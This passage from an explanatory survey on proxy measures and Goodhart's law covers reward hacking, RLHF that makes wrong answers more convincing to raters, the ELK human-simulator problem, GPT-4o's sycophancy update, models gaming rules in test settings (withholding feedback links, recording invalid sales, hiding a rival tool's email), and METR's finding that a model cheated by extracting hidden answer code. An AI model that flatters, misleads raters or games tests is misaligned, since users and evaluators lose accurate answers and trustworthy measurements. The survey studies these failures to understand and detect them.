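Changing the proxy can delay or prevent a fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n on mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. When the method subtracted a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, accuracy kept rising, which supports the extremal explanation.

Designers can also retrain the reward model during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final gold score. The second round therefore adds as much as the third and fourth combined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining.

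### Does a target cease to be a good measure?

The survey also claims that too much training on a flawed scoring system will eventually lower a model's actual quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. A scoring system that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong, but it still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm.

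Strathern's slogan is too strong for some cases, because a biased measure can still be better than none. The 3% of patients scored highest by the hospital model retrained to predict total costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, compared with about 3% for a random 3% of patients.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not always protect against heavy-tailed error in the reward. For example, if an error adds a million points to the reward for one answer, giving that answer once in a thousand times adds 1,000 points to the average reward while hardly changing the model's behaviour. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the value achieved on the true goal as high as one likes, provided the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal's value has no upper limit. These results don't settle what a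 particular trained model will do.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But the reassuring theorem also assumes independence, which they write "seems to be violated in practice", so it does not apply directly. The alarming theorem doesn't apply exactly either, because a model that accepts texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs. Its scores therefore have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

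In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart, in which continued optimisation works against the goal, "plausibly represents the default" under strong optimisation, and that nobody can tell in advance where this will begin. The first claim goes further than the evidence. The theorems show that this can happen under particular kinds of error, and the experimental results include a plateau as well as declines.

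Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score peaks for reward models of different sizes, and Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for finding the best number of answers to choose from. Both methods need gold scores, so designers who have only the proxy can't tell when more optimisation starts to make results worse. If they can measure the goal directly for even a small sample, they can compare cases near the cut-off with cases further above it. If those near the cut-off are better on average, selection has gone too far.

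## Models trained on human approval and grading rules

Designers can optimise a language model against a reward model, which has learned to score answers from human labels. Each label records which of two answers a person preferred. Most people can make that choice, but few could write a formula for a good answer to every question.

### From a comparison to a reward

The process starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and usually also from example answers that people wrote. The model produces two answers, a and b, to the same question, and a rater chooses between them. The reward model, typically another language model whose last layer outputs a single number, gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers a to b:

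P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices. If raters choose a in 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when a leads by log 3, or about 1.10 points, because the formula then gives 75%.

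The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so no particular score marks an acceptable answer. A rater who dislikes both answers still has to prefer one. The formula also puts all answers on one scale. If raters prefer a to b and b to c 75% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer a to c 90% of the time (odds of 3 × 3 to 1). If they prefer c to a, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

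In the last step, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A small β can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the starting model gives each equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives the warm answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it gives the warm answer 98% of the time.

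### Approval after a limited inspection

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in it. Correctness is the construct, which a large set of tests or experts with no time limit can establish. Approval, which one person gives after a few minutes, is a proxy label for correctness. The training reward is an automatic imitation of approval.

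Wen and colleagues' preparatory work on programming shows how far approval and correctness can differ. The raters, students with Python experience, mostly judged a program by running simple tests on it, an average of 2.4. The researchers then defined a training reward that checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. Passing all the tests, an average of 34, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

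A model can gain approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to spot. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the model gets 60% of its answers right, approval rises to 66%. Approval also rises to 66% if the model still gets half right but raters approve 42% of the wrong answers. The reward is the same in both cases, so training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

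### Reporting the facts or predicting the rater

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a similar problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. The system might then swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

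The prediction model can forecast that video correctly only if its calculations account for the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator converts the prediction model's representation of events into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

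If the raters make no mistakes in the training cases, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training favours neither. If the raters do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. For example, if they mislabel 20 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect direct translator matches 980 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

The report doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural solution, and say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find a direct translator or a human simulator. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, which is also why they don't want to rely on adding more cameras.

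One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the prediction model's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could game this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary without being any more informative about the diamond.

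### An experiment with misled raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice. Its training used one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers.

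The team then asked people to judge pre- and post-training outputs for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five raters had three minutes for each argument, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Rater error, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
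|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for passages from the model both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they didn't put in less effort.

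The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, but often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to a fraction of their length during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they couldn't recognise a right answer. This left persuasive argument as the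 main thing for the language model to learn.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference.

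They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models, but they found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems. They say the original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and the published paper does not mention the restriction.

The raters' errors in the table still measure how convincing those models had become, and they show what can happen when a reward contains almost no information about correctness. But they are a poor guide to how often normal RLHF misleads people. The repeat run shows that a reward model built from general human preferences can make answers more accurate when it is given the evidence.

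### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

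Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI wrote that these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a useful signal can have this effect. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

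| Weight on main reward | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither reward has changed, but training now favours the flattering answer.

A thumbs-up also records how a user feels at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic answer and regret following it a month later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

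*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had some warning, because some testers found the model slightly "off". Nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had rated the model favourably.

This fits the definition of specification gaming, since the behaviour earned high ratings and OpenAI rejected it after understanding its effect. But the explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it without the rewards and their weights. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they distinguish this training from standard RLHF, in which the developer recruits people to judge answers.

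### Scoring that rewards a guess

Grading against a known answer instead of by human approval removes the rater's weaknesses, but the scoring rule can still reward the wrong behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong scoring encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

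Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models can each answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70, although it also gives 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine used this kind of scoring.

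Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and state the charge in the instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t.

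For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2. On the test above, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model drops to 70 − 90 = −20.

Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that is 70% confident in an answer should give it if t is 0.5 and withhold it if t is 0.75. If the threshold is not stated, no single policy is best for every penalty unless the model is always right. A high threshold also has a drawback, because at t = 0.9 a model that is 85% confident of every answer should give none of them.

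The same problem arises when designers use right-or-wrong scoring as a training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that such rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase its wrong answers in other subjects. They have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and add a penalty equal to the squared error of q. The expected reward becomes

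p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. If that probability is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved both accuracy and the calibration of stated confidence.

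Scoring is only part of the explanation for false statements. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model trained on error-free text will still make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A better scoring rule can stop rewarding guesses about those birthdays, but it can't teach the model the correct dates. The argument about scoring shows the best strategy for a test, but it doesn't measure how many of the false statements real models make are due to scoring.

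### Eight chances to game the rules

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how often language models game the rules they work under. Besides the faulty unit tests, which they used with both easy and hard problems, and the missing article, their suite has five settings without programming:

- A customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work. Gaming means withholding the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones.
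- An email assistant sorts its user's messages. Gaming means hiding a message that recommends a better email assistant more often than one that recommends replacing a different tool.
- A sales agent is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. The only valid sale is worth about $30,000, so it can reach the quota only by recording an invalid one.
- In one multiple-choice test, the prompt says that the grader will give most points to a particular wrong answer.
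- In another, the model chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one with a low reward.

The models were xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All of them gamed the rules at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. These rankings may not hold for the newer models developers have released since.

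Some of the measured behaviors could have other explanations. For example, an agent might leave out the rating link because an angry customer wants the conversation to end, not to protect its score. The settings with faulty tests or an invalid sale give clearer evidence, because the model can succeed only by producing something false or breaking a rule.

The team compared four pairs of models with public weights to study the effect of training. In each pair, the second model was trained from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think.

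The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that behavior learned in training carries over to similar tasks.

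Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit rules, because some of the earlier models struggled in the more complicated settings and never reached a point where they could game them. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

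The team also tried two changes to the instructions. The first added guidance on what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping it. In the setting with the missing article, this reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well with the faulty unit tests. Across the three impossible tasks, it reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but had little effect on the others or slightly increased their gaming.

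For the second change, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit that the test measured. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate, and almost eliminated it in the sales setting. The researchers expect such an instruction to help less in ordinary use, because designers can only rule out exploits they have thought of.

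### Must a student inherit its supervisor's errors?

A model trained on flawed labels can be more accurate than the labels. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2024 as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a more capable student model learns only from a weaker supervisor's labels but predicts better than the supervisor. If this also holds for human raters, their mistakes need not limit the accuracy of the models they train.

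Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when this happens for linear models and squared error. In their main case, a supervisor's error splits into two parts. The student can represent e₁ from its inputs, but not e₂. Write A for the part of the truth that the student can't represent even with perfect labels. The average squared errors are then

supervisor: E[e₁²] + E[e₂²]

student: A + E[e₁²].

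The student beats its supervisor when E[e₂²] is greater than A.

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. Suppose two raters grade handwritten essays, and a student model trains on their grades but sees only typed copies. The first rater is swayed by handwriting, which is unrelated to the content, and the second by length. The student can learn only the bias toward length, so the first rater can be the better teacher even if their grades are less accurate.

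| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Rater's total error | Student's error if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater swayed by handwriting | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Rater swayed by length | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The second rater is twice as accurate, but the first rater's ratings train a better student model because the typed copies hide most of that rater's error.

This only partly answers the worry about approval. When raters misjudge a language model's answers, the cause is often something in the text, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. A language model can represent those features, so it can learn the raters' errors too. In Li and Cai's equations, a student that can represent more has a smaller A but may inherit more of e₁. The human simulator is the extreme case, a student that can represent every mistake its raters make.

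Designers also can't tell from the supervisors' labels alone whether a student has improved on them. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs and the same labels from two supervisors, but different true answers. In one, training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

Some correct labels are therefore necessary, though perhaps not many. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the student's size. Their proofs don't cover the nonlinear training that language models usually receive, so designers of those models would still have to test how many correct labels are enough.

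## Testing a model when the test uses the same label

Designers need some correct labels to tell whether a language model does better than the people who rated its answers. The same is true of any predictive model tested on labels from the same source as its training labels.

Write the label as the construct plus an error, Y = Y* + e, and compare two models, f and g. Their measured errors are their average squared errors against Y, and their true errors are the same averages against Y*. Expanding the squares gives

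measured error of f − measured error of g = true error of f − true error of g − 2E[e(f − g)].

If the errors are only noise, the last term is zero and the test compares the models fairly. But if f predicts higher values than g where the label is too high, and lower values where it is too low, the test overstates f's accuracy relative to g's. In the earlier example of near and distant patients, the admissions model's measured error is 0.012 lower than that of the correct probabilities, but its true error is 0.012 higher.

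### Scoring the model on other outcomes

Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking a model by training it on one proxy and scoring it on several others. Child protection agencies, for example, may record whether an investigator confirms abuse, whether a family accepts help, whether someone reports the family again and whether a child goes to hospital.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show that a change to a model can look better when tested against the training label but worse when tested against a second outcome. They used the synthetic version of the hospital data behind the study of the cost algorithm, and trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the same risk score, White patients had higher spending than Black patients. Adding race as an input made spending equal at the cut-off for referring patients to their doctors, so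 someone who tested only against spending would have approved the change. But it also widened the gap in chronic conditions, so that Black patients were even sicker than White patients with the same score.

The check gives stronger evidence when it finds a gap than when it finds none. Suppose that, among patients with the same score, 60% of group A and 40% of group B need care. A questionnaire that classifies each patient correctly 90% of the time would record 58% and 42%, so the gap would still be obvious. One that is right only 55% of the time would record 51% and 49%, and sampling error could easily hide that difference in a sample of 1,000 patients per group.

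Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one, and they assume that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased. But several outcomes can share the same flaw. For example, rearrest, conviction and a new jail term all normally begin with an arrest, so a model that predicts all three well may still be predicting where the police are.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

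An algorithm at St. George's Medical School learned from past admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. If it had been tested on more of those decisions, this bias would have counted as accuracy. A test of discriminant validity instead measures whether a score predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts something it should not.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns this into a statistical test, which works as follows when there are several acceptable outcomes:

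1. The analyst chooses the acceptable outcomes and one impermissible outcome, such as race.
2. For each outcome, a separate logistic regression converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This step uses cases that the final test leaves out.
3. The analyst calculates the loss for every outcome in every test case, and ranks the outcomes in each case from best predicted to worst.
4. The model passes if the impermissible outcome ranks worse on average than chance would explain. With three acceptable outcomes and one impermissible one, the average rank expected by chance is 2.5.

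The paper applies the test to a model for law school admissions. The model uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. These are its AUROCs for five outcomes:

| Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 0.63 |
| Cumulative law school grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race (White or not) | 0.89 |
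| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed the test for gender but not for race. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, while race was the best-predicted for 91%.

The 91% is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are White. After the second step, a score containing no information would give everyone a 93% probability of being White and a 50% probability of above-median grades. Its average cross-entropy loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, and it would predict race better than grades for 93% of students. The paper argues that calibrating the score separately for each outcome prevents differences in frequency from distorting the comparison, but calibration does not remove this advantage for race. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence of a problem, since it doesn't depend on how common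 each group is.

The same difficulty affects the paper's attempt to fix the model. A second version, trained to hide race, had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, down from 0.39 and below its correlations with the three acceptable outcomes, but it still failed the test. The paper says this is because recalibration can recover information about race that the raw scores conceal, but the high proportion of White students could produce the same result. A fairer test might measure how much the score reduces the loss for each outcome, compared with knowing only how common that outcome is.

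Failing the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. The paper also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, on data from Broward County, Florida. Its AUROC was 0.70 for rearrest within two years, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. COMPAS did not pass for age or race, though for race it only narrowly missed the required significance level (0.0255 against 0.025). Even a clear pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of reoffending.

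### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong a label would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose model A flags 150 patients who live near a hospital, and 60 of them have an emergency admission. Model B flags 150 patients who live far from a hospital, and 54 of them have one. Model A is better when judged by admissions.

Now suppose that the hospital admits only patients in need, and that it admits 90% of the near ones. About 67 of A's patients then needed care (60/0.9). B found more patients in need than A did if the hospital admits fewer than 81% of the distant ones, because 54/0.81 is also about 67. In the earlier example, the hospital admitted only half of the distant patients in need, and at that rate B would have found 108. The hospital can't establish the true percentage from this analysis, but it can see which percentage to investigate. Guerdan and colleagues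 note that existing methods mostly consider one source of bias at a time, whereas real labels often have several.

With synthetic data, researchers can set the true outcome as well as the label that stands in for it. In one simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with a known true outcome, two unbiased proxies for it and one biased proxy. A model trained on the biased proxy appeared fair when they tested it on that proxy, because cases from two groups with the same score had the same average proxy value, but their average true outcomes differed. Testing on either unbiased proxy also revealed a gap, though it was smaller on the noisier one.

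Such a simulation can show that a check works under stated conditions, but not that those conditions hold in a real hospital or court. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design synthetic data to highlight the problem their method solves, which can make them overconfident.

### Measuring the construct in a small sample

Direct measurement is often possible but too expensive to do for every case. A hospital could ask physicians to assess 200 randomly chosen distant patients. If 30% need care, the sample would estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points. Two hundred patients are far too few to train most models, but enough to show that a model's predicted rate of 15% is too low.

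The sample has to represent the people on whom the hospital will use the model. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta tried to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but those accounts came from a queue with too many suspicious ones. Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential information but preserved their relative sizes.

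Among the reviewed accounts, 31.9% were scams. After the team reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimated share fell to 3.0%. Three cheaper labels had looked like possible substitutes for expert judgement: one from a larger human review and two from language models. The label from the larger human review agreed strongly with the experts before reweighting, but afterwards it caught only 17.3% of scams. The language models' labels caught 31.6% and 30.1%, and the team rejected all three substitutes.

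The reweighted estimate of 3.0% is also uncertain. If reviewers check half of all suspicious accounts but only one in 1,000 of the others, each ordinary account they review represents 1,000, so finding one more scam among them could noticeably change the estimate. Darmon and colleagues found that their weights varied too much for the sample to describe the whole platform reliably, so they call 3.0% the best available estimate rather than the true value.

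Prediction-powered inference, a standard correction, would not have solved the problem. It takes the cheap label's average over all accounts and adds the average difference between expert and cheap labels in the reviewed sample. This lowered the estimate based on the larger human review from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted figure. The correction assumes that the reviewed accounts represent the whole platform, and they did not.

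Direct measurement can also show that a proxy is good enough for a limited purpose. Another Meta team wanted to know how product changes affected unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to settle. It checked a model's immediate predictions against the eventual results in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The predictions were poor for individual customers, but they got the direction of the overall effect right in 23 of the 27. The team decided to use them to judge whether a change helped or hurt, but not by how much. If future experiments resemble past ones, the predictions will give the wrong direction about one time in seven.

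### Is validity untestable if nobody observes the construct?

One objection is that nobody can check a label against a quantity they never observe. The alternatives are proxies too, so checking the label against them may seem only to replace one unsupported assumption with another.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* replies that a test can rule out a particular mistake without confirming that everything else is right. Economists similarly look for a policy's effect before the policy began. If they find one, something other than the policy is probably responsible, and they can learn this without knowing the policy's true effect. The test of discriminant validity likewise doesn't require measuring the construct, but it assumes that the acceptable outcomes reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does.

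The objection is right that data alone can't justify this assumption. Someone has to argue that law school grades reflect academic success better than race does, or that kidney function reflects health better than spending does. But some of these arguments are much stronger than others. In the study of the cost algorithm, it would be a strange coincidence if the laboratory results and vital signs were all wrong in the same direction. Measurements with different weaknesses can make a claim about need more or less credible, even though none measures need perfectly.

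### Three scores for one language model

The definition of a label also affects test results for AI systems that write software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same set of attempts. The estimates differed only in how METR treated cheating.

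| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

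The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats successfully in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure (2 of 10), 40% if the cheating attempts are discarded (2 of 5) and 70% if they count as successes (7 of 10). Only the last rate is above 50%, which would suggest a time horizon longer than 20 hours.

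Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, but it can understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the test to report a pass. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts at similar tasks. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding overstates its ability, because the discarded attempts differ from the rest, just as detained defendants can differ from released ones. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

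METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is also an extrapolation, because the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Transformer notes that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol far higher, so its ranking depends on the rule too.

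METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Correct programs that fail the test

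A benchmark can also mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests, most of which were written for the original human fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%).

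- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The original fix for one problem had repaired three faults, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

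The audit selected problems that a model had found hard, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, and there may be others among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside information, a perfect programmer without it would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

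Some models had already seen information about the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original fixes. Faulty tests make this exposure more useful, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix fails.

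OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all the tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That could be too low if the filter missed broken tasks, since neither review covered the other 445.

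Errors in this benchmark can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the smaller count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of that model's passes must have come from broken ones. The engineers found that tests in 9.4% of the benchmark check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

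OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people interpret them. But anyone can check examples such as the missing function name against the public problems. The audits show that a few points' difference between scores could come from the tests, not that models had stopped improving at programming.

### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers had earlier disagreed about how to interpret sudden jumps in scores. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, such as adding long numbers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric.

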